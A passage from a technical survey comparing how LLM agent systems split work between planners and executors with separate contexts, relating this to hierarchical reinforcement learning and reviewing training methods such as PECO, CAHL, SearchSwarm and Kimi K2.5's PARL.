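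Ordinary Claude Code subagents isolate both sides, as *CoDA* does, but Claude Code keeps their contexts afterward. It stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and the main agent can resume most subagents with their full history. This could solve the installation problem described earlier, in which an executor finds a working setting that isn't needed again until ten steps later. The main agent could ask the subagent that solved the first permission error for the setting, without having read its log. However, the main agent would have to know which subagent to ask, and two of the built-in types, Explore and Plan, cannot be resumed.

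When subagents can start their own subagents, each one can fail by passing its whole task down to the next. Claude Code limits the depth, currently to three layers by default. *LCM* (2026) describes a different safeguard. Before delegating, a subagent must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the program rejects the request and tells it to do the work itself. Each level therefore has a smaller job than the one above, so the chain has to end.

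### A separate model as the executor

*Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025) also isolates both roles but gives them to different models. Zhang trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the Planner and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, without further training, as the Toolcaller. The Planner writes a sub-question in ordinary language, and the Toolcaller searches the web, several times if necessary, and returns a summary. In *CoDA*, by contrast, the same small model that plans also has to read the documents.

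That difference complicates Zhang's main example, a question about the birthplace of the mother of Ernst I, Prince of Hohenlohe-Langenburg. Search-R1, a single-context agent, read raw search results in which the first entry described Ernst's marriage to Princess Feodora of Leiningen. It mistook his wife for his mother and gave the wife's birthplace. The Toolcaller correctly identified the mother as Countess Amalie Henriette of Solms-Baruth. Zhang credits the cleaner text that the Planner received. But a model had to read the search results in both systems, and in *Agent-as-Tool* that model was GPT-4o-mini, so the better result may come from using a model that reads search results better.

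A second example compares the Planner before and after training, with the contexts separate in both cases. The question is where the father of the bishop Edward Dunn graduated. Before training, the Planner sent the Toolcaller almost the whole problem as one query, for information on the education of Dunn's father. The Toolcaller found nothing specific. The Planner rephrased the query, received a mixture of facts about different men called Edward Dunn, and gave the wrong Cambridge college. After training, the Planner split the problem into two queries. The first identified the father as Andrew Hunter Dunn, and the second was for where Andrew Hunter Dunn had graduated. The Planner's answer, Corpus Christi College, was correct.

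The untrained Planner failed even though its context was clean, because isolation does not make a model divide a question well. The example also suggests how much the design relies on the executor when the planner does badly. The Toolcaller was allowed to search repeatedly and could have worked out the intermediate step itself, but it did not.

### Plans made before any results

A planner can have even less to read than in *CoDA*. In ReWOO, which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, introduced, the Planner writes the whole plan before any tool has run and never sees a result. Each step stores its output under a label, such as E1, and later steps can refer to it. For the bus-station question, a plan might be:

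1. Look up *A Cosmic Christmas* in Wikipedia and store the page as E1.
2. Ask a language model which company E1 names as the producer, and store the answer as E2.
3. Look up the company E2 and store the page as E3.
4. Ask a language model which city E3 gives for the headquarters, and store the answer as E4.
5. Search for the Greyhound station in E4 and store the results as E5.

Components called Workers carry out the steps, and the program replaces each label with the stored text. Finally, a Solver, another call to a language model, reads the question, the plan and all the evidence, and writes the answer.

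This design protects the plan from pollution but not the answer. With five searches of 4,000 tokens each, the Solver would have 20,000 tokens of documents in its context, as many as a single-context agent has at its last call. ReWOO saves tokens by making fewer calls. If the fixed instructions are c₀ tokens long and each search adds k tokens, ReWOO with n searches processes about 2c₀ + n·k input tokens in total. For the five searches, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, that is 22,000 tokens, against 66,000 for the single-context agent, not counting tokens processed by the tools themselves.

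On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, ReWOO with GPT-3.5 used an average of 1,986 tokens per question and answered 42.4% correctly. ReAct used about five times as many tokens (9,795) and answered slightly fewer questions correctly (40.8%). The same model reached 41.6% by reasoning step by step without tools, so these questions were a weak test of tool use.

Xu and colleagues also read through 100 failures of each system and assigned one or more causes to each.

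| Cause | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that misled or strayed from the question | 76 | 51 |
| A search that found nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Context limit reached | 18 | 0 |
| Correct evidence but a wrong conclusion | 3 | 11 |
| Faulty or ambiguous question | 17 | 17 |

ReAct often alternated between two failing tools until it filled GPT-3.5's 4,096-token context. ReWOO could not fall into that loop because its Planner received no report of tool failures. However, its plans sometimes relied on a page containing a fact, such as a person's age, that was not there. Its Solver also drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence more often than ReAct did, as might be expected when all the reading is left to a single call at the end.

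Planning without observing the environment is also impractical in unfamiliar surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of a simulated household task in which the agent must put a vase in a safe. The room has a dozen shelves and several drawers and cabinets, and nothing indicates where the vase is. A Planner that cannot observe the room has to list every place the vase might be.

One compromise is to plan everything in advance and look at the results only if something goes wrong. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared this with step-by-step planning in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using four models and questions that required either structured databases or Wikipedia. The full-horizon planner wrote a complete sequence of tool calls, and wrote a new one only when a call returned no valid result. The step-by-step planner chose one call at a time and read every result.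 Both had the same tools and worked examples. The table gives accuracy on GrailQA, one of four database benchmarks, and on bundles of up to five HotpotQA questions.

| Model | GrailQA: full plan | GrailQA: step by step | HotpotQA: full plan | HotpotQA: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 60.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.2% | 74.0% | 51.7% | 61.5% |
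| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 54.5% | 51.9% |

Across all the benchmarks, step-by-step planning took between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens. Otani and colleagues conclude that it has no consistent advantage in accuracy, which is true for most combinations of model and benchmark. But Qwen3's gain of almost ten points on the HotpotQA bundles is a clear exception, and it is significant in their own statistical model.

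Gemini may have done poorly when planning step by step because it kept repeating tool calls. On GrailQA, it repeated an identical call in 29.3% of questions when planning step by step, against 1.9% with a full plan. On the HotpotQA bundles, the rates were 45.5% and 5.9%. When Otani and colleagues made the search tool less reliable by letting it return only the top document, the step-by-step rate rose to 66.9%. They suggest that writing out the whole remaining plan pushes the model to reconsider its approach, whereas a model that chooses only the next call tends to repeat the last one.

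This is weak evidence for isolation, because the experiment varied when the planner looks at results and mostly didn't change how much clutter they contained. The full-horizon planner reads fewer results, but when a call fails, it receives the same history of calls and results that the step-by-step planner would have. In the HotpotQA test, the tools were also subagents that returned short answers to both planners, so neither planner had to read raw documents. A replanning rule that waits for an empty result also misses some failures, because a search that returns the wrong person counts as a success.

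Studies of web agents give mixed evidence on replanning. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested planning methods on 158 difficult web tasks and found fixed plans more consistent. Agents that revised their plans as they went often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked sub-tasks as finished too early. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), however, a single round of replanning after the agent had explored the site substantially improved success. The new plans matched human plans less closely than the original ones, but the agents completed more of their sub-goals. A planner on an unfamiliar website evidently needs some information from execution. An executor could explore the site and send back a short report, which would give the planner that information without adding the pages to its context.

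## Isolating information compared with abstracting over time

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning*, which divides an agent into a level that sets sub-tasks and a level that carries them out, existed long before language models could call tools. *CoDA* takes its structure from that work, but Liu and colleagues say they use it for a different purpose. If they are right, some of the older theory does not apply to planners and executors with separate contexts.

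Most of the older work concerns *temporal abstraction*, in which a high-level policy chooses courses of action that last many steps. For example, deciding to drive to another city is a single choice that leads to thousands of small movements.

### Options

The usual starting point is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

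Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action of any length, which they called *options*. An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door could start in any state where there is a door. Its policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would end once the door was open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

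Because options take varying numbers of steps, choosing among them is a *semi-Markov* decision process. The best value the agent can achieve from state s is

V(s) = max over options o of E[r + γᵏ·V(s′)]

where k is the number of steps that o runs, r is the discounted reward it collects on the way, and s′ is the state in which it stops. With k = 1, this is the standard equation for single actions.

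Sutton and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent two options per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. To plan a route, the agent repeatedly applied the equation to every cell, starting from the goal. Accurate values spread by only one cell per round with single moves, but reached every cell after two rounds with the hallway options. Options also got the agent to the goal much sooner when it learned by trial and error, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent could not solve the task by planning with the hallway options alone and needed the single moves as well.

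The agent in this example always knows which cell it is in. McGovern, Precup and colleagues state in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* that they keep the original description of the state and change only the timing of the actions.

### Feudal learning, MAXQ and FeUdal Networks

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton divided a 32-by-32 maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each region at each level. A manager could order the level below to move to a neighbouring region or to search the current one for the goal. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewarded its subordinate for obeying even if the order was a mistake, so the lower levels could learn to move around before the agent had reached the goal. Under *information hiding*, a manager knew the state only in as much detail as its own choices required, and did not know how its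 subordinates had carried out an order.

Dayan and Hinton compared this system with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. The feudal system was slower at first, because it wasted moves learning which orders were impossible. It then overtook Q-learning because it could explore region by region. They warn that they did little to tune either system.

The MAXQ method, which Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduced, makes it easier to reuse what an agent has learned. In his main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another. Collecting and delivering both include a smaller sub-task, driving to a marked place. MAXQ splits the value of doing sub-task a as part of task i into two terms:

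Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward during the sub-task, and C is the expected reward for completing the larger task afterwards. V does not depend on which larger task the sub-task belongs to, so the taxi can learn once how to drive to a place and use the result for both purposes.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applies the feudal idea to neural networks that play video games with rare rewards. A Manager network learns its own representation of the game and sets a direction of change within it to aim for over about ten steps. A Worker network chooses every action and earns an extra reward for moving in that direction. The two networks share the component that processes the screen, so neither is isolated from the information available to the other.

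| Method | Main problem addressed | What the upper level observes |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Planning and exploring one small step at a time | The full state |
| Feudal learning | Exploring a large space | A coarse version of the state |
| MAXQ | Learning the same sub-task more than once | The variables relevant to its choice |
| FeUdal Networks | Rewards that come long after the actions that earned them | The same screen as the lower level |

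The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) lists exploration, credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a result) and transfer to new tasks as the main challenges that hierarchy helps with. However, the final policy is often somewhat worse. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors greatly reduces what a robot has to learn, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

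### Is the purpose of CoDA different?

Liu and colleagues argue that classical hierarchies mainly shorten the sequence of decisions, which makes exploration and delayed rewards easier to handle, and that *CoDA*'s split limits what the planner reads. They therefore conclude that *CoDA* uses the classical hierarchy for "informational decoupling rather than purely for temporal credit assignment".

Let h(t) be the full record of a run up to step t. A single-context agent chooses every action based on h(t). Temporal abstraction reduces the number of steps at which the upper level has to choose. Context isolation replaces h(t) with a much shorter record m(t), which contains only the messages that reached the planner. If these changes are separate, an agent should be able to have either one without the other.

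| | Planning decisions use the full record | Planning decisions use selected messages |
|---|---|---|
| **One decision per step** | A ReAct agent | A fresh context for every step |
| **One decision per long sub-task** | Long sub-tasks in a shared context | *CoDA*, when a sub-task takes several searches |

Suppose an agent working on the *Fidelio* question commits to identifying the composer, searches until it has done so, and only then chooses its next sub-task, all in one context. It makes few planning decisions, but it makes each of them with every earlier search result in its context. In a million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, by contrast, a program gave the current position to a fresh model call for each move. Each context was short, but the system still had to make a million separate decisions.

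*CoDA* is often closer to this second case than its hierarchical design suggests. The planner makes fewer decisions than a single-context agent only when sub-tasks need several searches. In the earlier five-hop example, with one search per hop, it makes just as many. Liu and colleagues also give all of the model's tokens in a run the same credit during training, so the hierarchy does not help to identify which decisions mattered. Both facts support their claim about the hierarchy's purpose.

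The word "hierarchical" is therefore a poor guide to what a system does. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve mathematics problems with code. Its high-level policy decides whether to run the code written so far or continue writing, and its low-level policy writes the next token. The high-level policy chooses again at every token, and both policies use the entire history, so this hierarchy involves neither long commitments nor isolation. The paper uses "decoupling" to mean that the model can write code without running it immediately. The method still beat the strongest alternative by 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on model size.

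The four cases show that the two properties are distinct, but not which one is responsible when a system with both does well. A planner that delegates a sub-task requiring ten searches has both fewer decisions to make and less text to read. A fair test of isolation would compare such a system with an agent that works through the same sub-tasks in a shared context.

### Information hiding before language models

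Earlier work raises a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' first premise. Dayan and Hinton made information hiding one of their two central principles. Dietterich wrote that creating opportunities to ignore parts of the state was perhaps the most important reason for using hierarchy. Sutton and colleagues also allowed options to use a more detailed description of the state than the policy that selects them does.

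Dietterich's experiments on the taxi problem supported his view. While the taxi is on its way to collect a passenger, the passenger's destination does not affect any decision, and while it is driving to a given place, it does not matter whether the passenger is on board. Ordinary Q-learning has to store 3,000 values for this problem. MAXQ needs 14,000 if each sub-task uses the whole state, but only 632 if each uses just the information relevant to it. In Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning when sub-tasks used the whole state, and much faster when they used only the relevant information. Temporal abstraction alone therefore slowed learning in these experiments, and the advantage came from leaving out irrelevant information.

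Context isolation therefore has clear precedents in classical hierarchies, which left out information as well as abstracting over time. But they left it out for a different reason. Dietterich's agents could observe the complete state whenever they needed it, and extra variables only gave them more values to learn. A taxi agent that stores a separate value for every possible destination needs more experience, but once it has learned those values, knowing the destination does not make it drive any worse. In another of Dietterich's navigation tasks, ordinary Q-learning was slower than MAXQ with state abstraction but ended up with a slightly better policy, reaching the goal in about one fewer step on average.

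Reading the full record can make a language model's decisions worse even after training, as the experiments on distractors and earlier mistakes showed. This is a different reason for hiding information, and it applies most clearly to *CodeDelegator*, which involves no training. In *CoDA* the two reasons are harder to separate, because shorter contexts may also make reinforcement learning easier, much as they did for the taxi.

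The newer reason also applies only while long records mislead models, which may change. If a future model could read them without being misled, isolation might still save money or speed up training, but it would no longer improve the model's decisions.

### What the planner can no longer observe

Earlier researchers knew that leaving information out can also cause problems. Dayan and Hinton warned that what happens next may depend on details finer than a manager can observe, which can make a problem impossible to solve. Dietterich called their way of hiding information unsafe because it gave the agent only a partial view of the state, and said this was why they could not prove that their method would converge.

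An isolated planner has a similar problem when two executor runs produce the same message but call for different next steps, because it cannot choose correctly in both cases. Suppose an executor returns the name of a film company, and 10% of such answers are wrong, with nothing in the message to distinguish them. A planner that accepts every answer will build on a wrong one 10% of the time. A more capable planner may notice when an answer is implausible, but it cannot identify wrong answers that look just like the right ones.

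A *CoDA* planner has two advantages over Dayan and Hinton's managers. Their managers chose an order based on the agent's current location and the order they had received, whereas a *CoDA* planner keeps all the results it has received and can detect conflicts among them. It can also send out another executor to check a doubtful answer, though this takes more calls. But it has less information than they did about how its orders were carried out. Dayan and Hinton held that a manager needs some measure of the effort spent carrying out its order. A *CoDA* planner receives only the answer, which doesn't show whether the executor found it immediately or after several failed searches.

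Dietterich identified five conditions under which an agent can safely ignore part of the state, and two of them are useful for thinking about handoffs. First, a variable is irrelevant to a sub-task if it affects neither the rewards in that sub-task nor how the relevant variables change. For instance, the film's title does not matter to an executor looking for a bus station in Toronto. Second, some sub-tasks lead from many starting points to the same result. The taxi is always at the passenger's location once it has collected them, so later decisions do not depend on where it started. Similarly, many different searches can end with the name "Beethoven", and the planner usually has no further use for how it was found.

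The second condition fails when delay matters, because the starting point affects how long the sub-task takes. For a planner with a fixed budget of calls, the number of calls an executor used may matter as much as its answer.

Dietterich's conditions are practical to check in the taxi problem because a programmer can list the variables and work out what each one affects. Nobody can do this for a web search or a large software project. The proofs for MAXQ therefore do not apply when an executor discards a page or an error log on a guess that it will be irrelevant later.

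### Subagents as options

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues proposed a direct correspondence between subagents and options in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (September 2026). They study *skill packages*, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files for a particular kind of task. An agent can load the instructions into its own context and follow them, or pass the sub-task to a subagent that has them. They recommend that each package intended for a subagent state what the subagent needs and what it will return.

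| Part of an option | Corresponding part of a subagent |
|---|---|
| Initiation set | Input contract: what the main agent must supply |
| Policy | The model, following the package's instructions |
| Termination condition | Output contract: what the subagent must return |

One of their packages scans a software project for known security flaws. Its input contract requires an audit plan that includes the location of the project's dependency list and where to save the report. Its output contract specifies a saved report and a count of the flaws by severity. A second package takes that report as input and turns it into a table. The two can run in sequence without sharing a context, just as an agent can follow one option with another. In tests on a benchmark called SkillsBench, subagents did better than loaded instructions only when the packages had such contracts.

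The correspondence helps with designing handoffs, but it is looser than the table suggests. An option acts on the state of the environment, which it can observe from its first step, so the higher level has to choose well but never has to explain the situation. A subagent starts with its instructions and whatever the main agent chose to write. Even if the main agent calls the right subagent at the right moment, the subagent can fail because the main agent left out a file path. Piriyakulkij and colleagues recognize this as an additional delegation problem.

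Options and subagents also differ in how they terminate. An option's termination condition determines when it stops, and the higher level then observes the state it has reached. A subagent's output contract describes what its final message should contain, but does not ensure that the subagent stops at the right time or that the message is true. The subagent may also have changed files that the message does not mention, in which case the main agent has to choose its next step without knowing the full state.

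This also affects the value equation, because the state s′ on the right-hand side is the full state in which the option stopped, which a main agent does not have. The equation still makes sense if the agent uses its own record of messages in place of the state, but the value is then the best that any planner could achieve with those messages. That may be well below what a planner with the full record could in principle achieve.

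Isolation also rules out interruption, one of the more useful techniques for options. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can improve its behaviour by checking at each step whether to continue the current option or switch to a better one. McGovern and colleagues tested this on a route marked by seven landmarks, with one option for travelling to each. The best route that completed every option took 600 steps. When the agent could abandon an option early and cut the corner, it took 474, compared with 425 for the best possible route. To decide when to switch, the higher level has to observe the state while the option is running. In the arrangement that Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe, the main agent receives nothing until the subagent has finished, so it cannot stop a search that has already found the answer or gone in the wrong direction. Progress reports would make interruption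 possible, but each report would add text to the context that isolation is meant to keep short.

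## Training the planner and the executor together

An isolated planner cannot step in while an executor is working, so each role has to be good at its job beforehand. Reinforcement learning can teach both roles, but a run with one planner and several executors produces many separate texts and only one final answer, so the training method must assign each text a share of the credit or blame.

### One reward for a whole run

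*CoDA* trains its model with PECO (Planner-Executor Co-Optimization), in which the model attempts each training question k times. Each attempt, or *rollout*, consists of one planner trajectory, from the question to the final answer, and one trajectory for every executor that the planner started. Liu and colleagues give every trajectory in a rollout the same reward, which depends mainly on the planner's final answer.

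PECO builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. If Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all k rewards) / (standard deviation of all k rewards)

Training makes the model's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The answer contributes 6·F1 − 3 to the reward, where F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

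Suppose the model attempts the bus-station question four times.

| Rollout | Final answer | F1 | Answer reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toronto Coach Terminal | 1 | 3 | 1.51 |
| 2 | Toronto | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Culver City | 0 | −3 | −0.90 |
| 4 | Union Station | 0 | −3 | −0.90 |

In rollout 4, the first two executors correctly found Nelvana and Toronto, and only the third made a mistake. PECO still applies −0.90 to every token written by any of the three, so it discourages the two good searches as strongly as the bad one. If an executor in rollout 1 pointlessly ran the same search three times, PECO encourages the repetition.

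Over many rollouts, such errors partly cancel out. Suppose the first executor finds the right company half the time, and the final answer is correct in 40% of those cases and never otherwise. With rewards of 3 and −3, a successful rollout has an advantage of about 2 and a failed one about −0.5. A correct first search therefore averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one averages −0.5. Training favors correct searches on average, even though it punishes them more often than it rewards them, but the model needs many attempts to learn which searches were good.

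### How the update works

For each token yₜ, PECO compares the probability under the current parameters with the probability under the parameters that produced the rollout:

ρₜ = π_new(yₜ | Cₜ) / π_old(yₜ | Cₜ)

It then maximises

min(ρₜ·A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" limits ρₜ to the given range. With ε = 0.2, making a token from rollout 1 more probable brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%. For a token from rollout 4, the limit is a fall of 20%. This prevents a few lucky or unlucky rollouts from changing the model too much at once. A further penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference version of itself.

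Training keeps the two contexts separate because Cₜ is only the context of the role that wrote the token. When PECO adjusts the planner's decision to ask where Nelvana has its headquarters, Cₜ contains the question, the first sub-task and the answer "Nelvana", but none of the 20 documents. Both roles use the same parameters, so what the model learns as an executor can also change how it plans.

Each context also contains text that the current role did not write. PECO multiplies the objective for each token by a mask, which is 1 for the role's own output and 0 for anything it received. The words "Toronto, Ontario" therefore count in the executor's trajectory, where they are an action, but not in the planner's, where they are an observation. Without the mask, the planner would learn to predict its executors' answers, and the executors would learn to reproduce text from Wikipedia.

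### Why the answer alone was not enough

Liu and colleagues add two more parts to the reward. The *format reward* gives one point if the planner uses the required tags for sub-tasks and answers, and another if all the executors use theirs. If all four rollouts in the example earned both points, the advantages would stay the same, because the calculation subtracts the mean. This reward therefore affects training only while some rollouts break the format.

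The *refinement reward*, a bonus for a rollout in which the executors' summaries contain the correct final answer, slightly reduces the credit problem. If an executor finds "Toronto Coach Terminal" and the planner then answers "Toronto", the rollout still earns the bonus. But an executor's discovery of Nelvana doesn't count toward the bonus, because the test checks only for the final answer. The bonus also goes to every trajectory in the rollout, including the planner's.

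The table gives F1 scores averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, along with separate scores for two of the multi-hop benchmarks. The last row gives scores for the same planner-executor design with instructions but no training.

| Version | Average | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.289 |
| No refinement reward | 0.452 | 0.373 | 0.215 |
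| Answer reward only | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.085 |
| Prompting, no training | 0.42 | about 0.34 | about 0.20 |

With the answer reward alone, the model often stopped using the executor to search and answered directly. It ended up scoring far below the untrained version. This is probably because a small model often breaks the delegation format early in training, and a guess from memory then scores at least as well as a failed attempt to delegate. Once the model stops delegating, it produces no successful examples of delegation to learn from.

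Training helped this 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.50 with the full method and 0.42 with prompting. Liu and colleagues did not test a version in which only one role learned, so the gain cannot be attributed specifically to training the roles together.

### Deleting tool outputs only after training

Liu and colleagues' objection to deleting old tool outputs from a single context also concerns training. They say that deletion *can* create a mismatch with the contexts the model was trained on, then conclude that the mismatch "cripples" the model's reasoning. They report no experiment that tests this.

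The concern is reasonable, though the size of the problem is unknown. Mittal's models did worse with shortened histories, but the lost information may be enough to explain that. A direct test would train one agent on full histories and another on histories without old documents, then run both with the documents deleted. If the second agent did much better, the mismatch would be real. If it also matched *CoDA*, solving the mismatch would not require separate roles.

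### A separate reward for each role

One alternative is to find out what each role contributed. In *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a system called MSARL, made up of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, to solve mathematics problems. A Reasoner plans the solution and writes code. A Helper reads the code and its output and briefly explains both to the Reasoner.

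To train the Helper, MSARL pauses a solution at its last tool call and samples several explanations of the same output. The Reasoner completes the solution from each one, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The branches share the same beginning, so a difference in outcome must come from the explanation or from chance in the final steps. This assigns credit much more precisely than PECO does, but it requires generating several endings for each attempt.

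As published, the formula for the Reasoner's advantage gives zero for every line of reasoning, however good, so the Reasoner would learn nothing. The formula averages the Helper's advantages across the branches, and those always add up to zero. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, for example, the advantages are about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Averaging the raw rewards and comparing the averages across different lines of reasoning would avoid this problem. The code may do something similar, but the paper does not describe it.

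The results also don't establish an advantage for either design. Wang, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 55.9% for MSARL over five benchmarks, against 50.0% for the strongest single-agent system. But the plain averages of the individual scores in their table are 43.5% for trained MSARL, 45.4% for the untrained version and 46.0% for the single agent. Trained MSARL was slightly ahead of the single agent on the two larger benchmarks and behind by one or two questions on each of the three smaller ones. Each solution also allowed only one tool call, so tool outputs could not accumulate.

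*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the planner writes sub-tasks that its executor cannot carry out. In one example, a user gives a password and asks the system to add migraines to his medical profile. An untuned planner passes on only "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom", and the executor invents the password "password123". After training with the paper's method, CAHL, the planner includes the real password in the sub-task.

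CAHL trains two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It rewards the planner, which writes a complete plan, for including the correct argument values and for how closely the executor's actions match a reference solution. It rewards the executor separately at each step, for using a valid format and choosing the right tool and arguments. Unlike PECO, CAHL doesn't penalize a good executor when a later step fails, but it needs a reference solution for every step, whereas CoDA needs only the final answer. CAHL's executor also receives the results of earlier steps, so the two roles are not fully isolated.

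Unlike Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training only one role. The BFCL and API-Bank benchmarks test whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

| Version | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | API-Bank, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level agent | 57.0% | 13.3% | 61.8% |
| Planner trained, executor frozen | 50.3% | 11.4% | 67.5% |
| Executor trained, planner frozen | 53.3% | 15.3% | 73.0% |
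| Both trained | 61.1% | 18.8% | 75.5% |
| Executor from joint training, used alone | 59.2% | 20.5% | 73.4% |

Training both roles gave the best overall scores, and on BFCL a pair with only one role trained did worse than no hierarchy. This is better evidence for joint training than anything in the *CoDA* experiments. But much of the gain came from a better executor, since the last row shows that most of the improvement on API-Bank remained when the executor worked without a planner. On multi-turn tasks, where one might expect planning to matter most, the executor did slightly better alone. The planner also raised the average time for a multi-turn dialogue from 7.8 to 13.2 seconds.

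### A hierarchy inside one model

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, by Wang and colleagues, adds a "run the code" token to the model's vocabulary, so the model decides when to run code without assigned roles or a separate controller. The paper also corrects the training objective so that each update changes the model's probabilities roughly as it would change those of a two-level system with such a controller.

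They also built a version with an external controller. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 7.2 points lower than the single model's, depending on model size. They suggest that the controller had too little information about the model's internal state, so a better controller might close the gap. The method does not teach a model to leave old tool outputs out of its context.

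### Learning from examples of delegation

A model can also learn to delegate by imitation. For *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed instructions that led capable models to delegate well on difficult research questions. They recorded the runs and trained a smaller model to reproduce them, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. As in PECO, a mask excludes tool outputs and subagents' reports from the main agent's training objective.

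Lan and colleagues kept a main agent's trajectory only if its final answer was correct, and a subagent's only if the main agent it served had succeeded. This makes the credit problem milder, because a good subagent trajectory from a failed run is left out of the data, whereas PECO would penalize it. A poor subagent trajectory from a successful run can still become a training example, although they removed runs with obvious faults such as repeated identical calls or invented citations. In some runs they also paired a strong main agent with weaker subagents and kept only the main agent's trajectory, expecting that unreliable reports would force it to check results more carefully.

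Before this training, the smaller model never used the delegation tool, even with the full instructions. Afterwards, delegation made up more than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Accuracy there rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. The best earlier model of the same size had reached 67.9% with a different way of managing its context, so delegation worked about as well as that method.

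Some of the gain did not come from isolation. Lan and colleagues turned off the delegation tool and gave the trained model a single context, and it scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, against 43.5% for the original model. Much of this improvement may come from the subagent trajectories in the training data. The subagents never had the delegation tool, so each of their trajectories was an example of a model searching on its own in one context. Lan and colleagues consider the result especially notable because the training data contained no runs without the tool, but that is true only of the main agents' runs.

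### How larger models learn to delegate

Moonshot AI rejected joint training for its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a method called PARL (Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning), which trains only the main agent, or *orchestrator*. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations, much like search results. Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to tell from the final answer how well each one did, and so how much credit it should get. Freezing them also keeps the orchestrator's environment stable while it learns.

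PARL's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The last term measures success on the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because without it the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, a failure that the Kimi team calls *serial collapse*. *CoDA*'s small model did something similar when it stopped using its executor. But this reward alone can lead the orchestrator to start useless subagents, so the middle term rewards sub-tasks that subagents actually finish. The first two terms shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for task success.

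The Kimi team also limits the number of *critical steps* in each run. This count includes the orchestrator's own steps but only the slowest subagent's steps in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the group counts as 21 critical steps. Adding more short sub-tasks doesn't lower the count, but splitting the longest into two parallel halves of 10 steps lowers it to 11. This teaches the orchestrator to save time, which is a different goal from keeping its context clean.

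On broad search tasks, the swarm reached an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. According to Kimi's launch announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps without predefined roles. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. It also identifies K2.5 as the only industrial system it covers whose developer openly describes training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, has not made public how it trained the models behind Codex to delegate. The published details on K2.5 are still not enough to reproduce the work.

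Joint training probably matters most when the executor still has a lot to learn, which would explain the apparent conflict between Moonshot's choice and the CAHL results. Freezing the executor hurt performance in CAHL, but that executor was a 7-billion-parameter model with no training on the task, whereas Kimi's subagents came from a model that could already search and use tools well.

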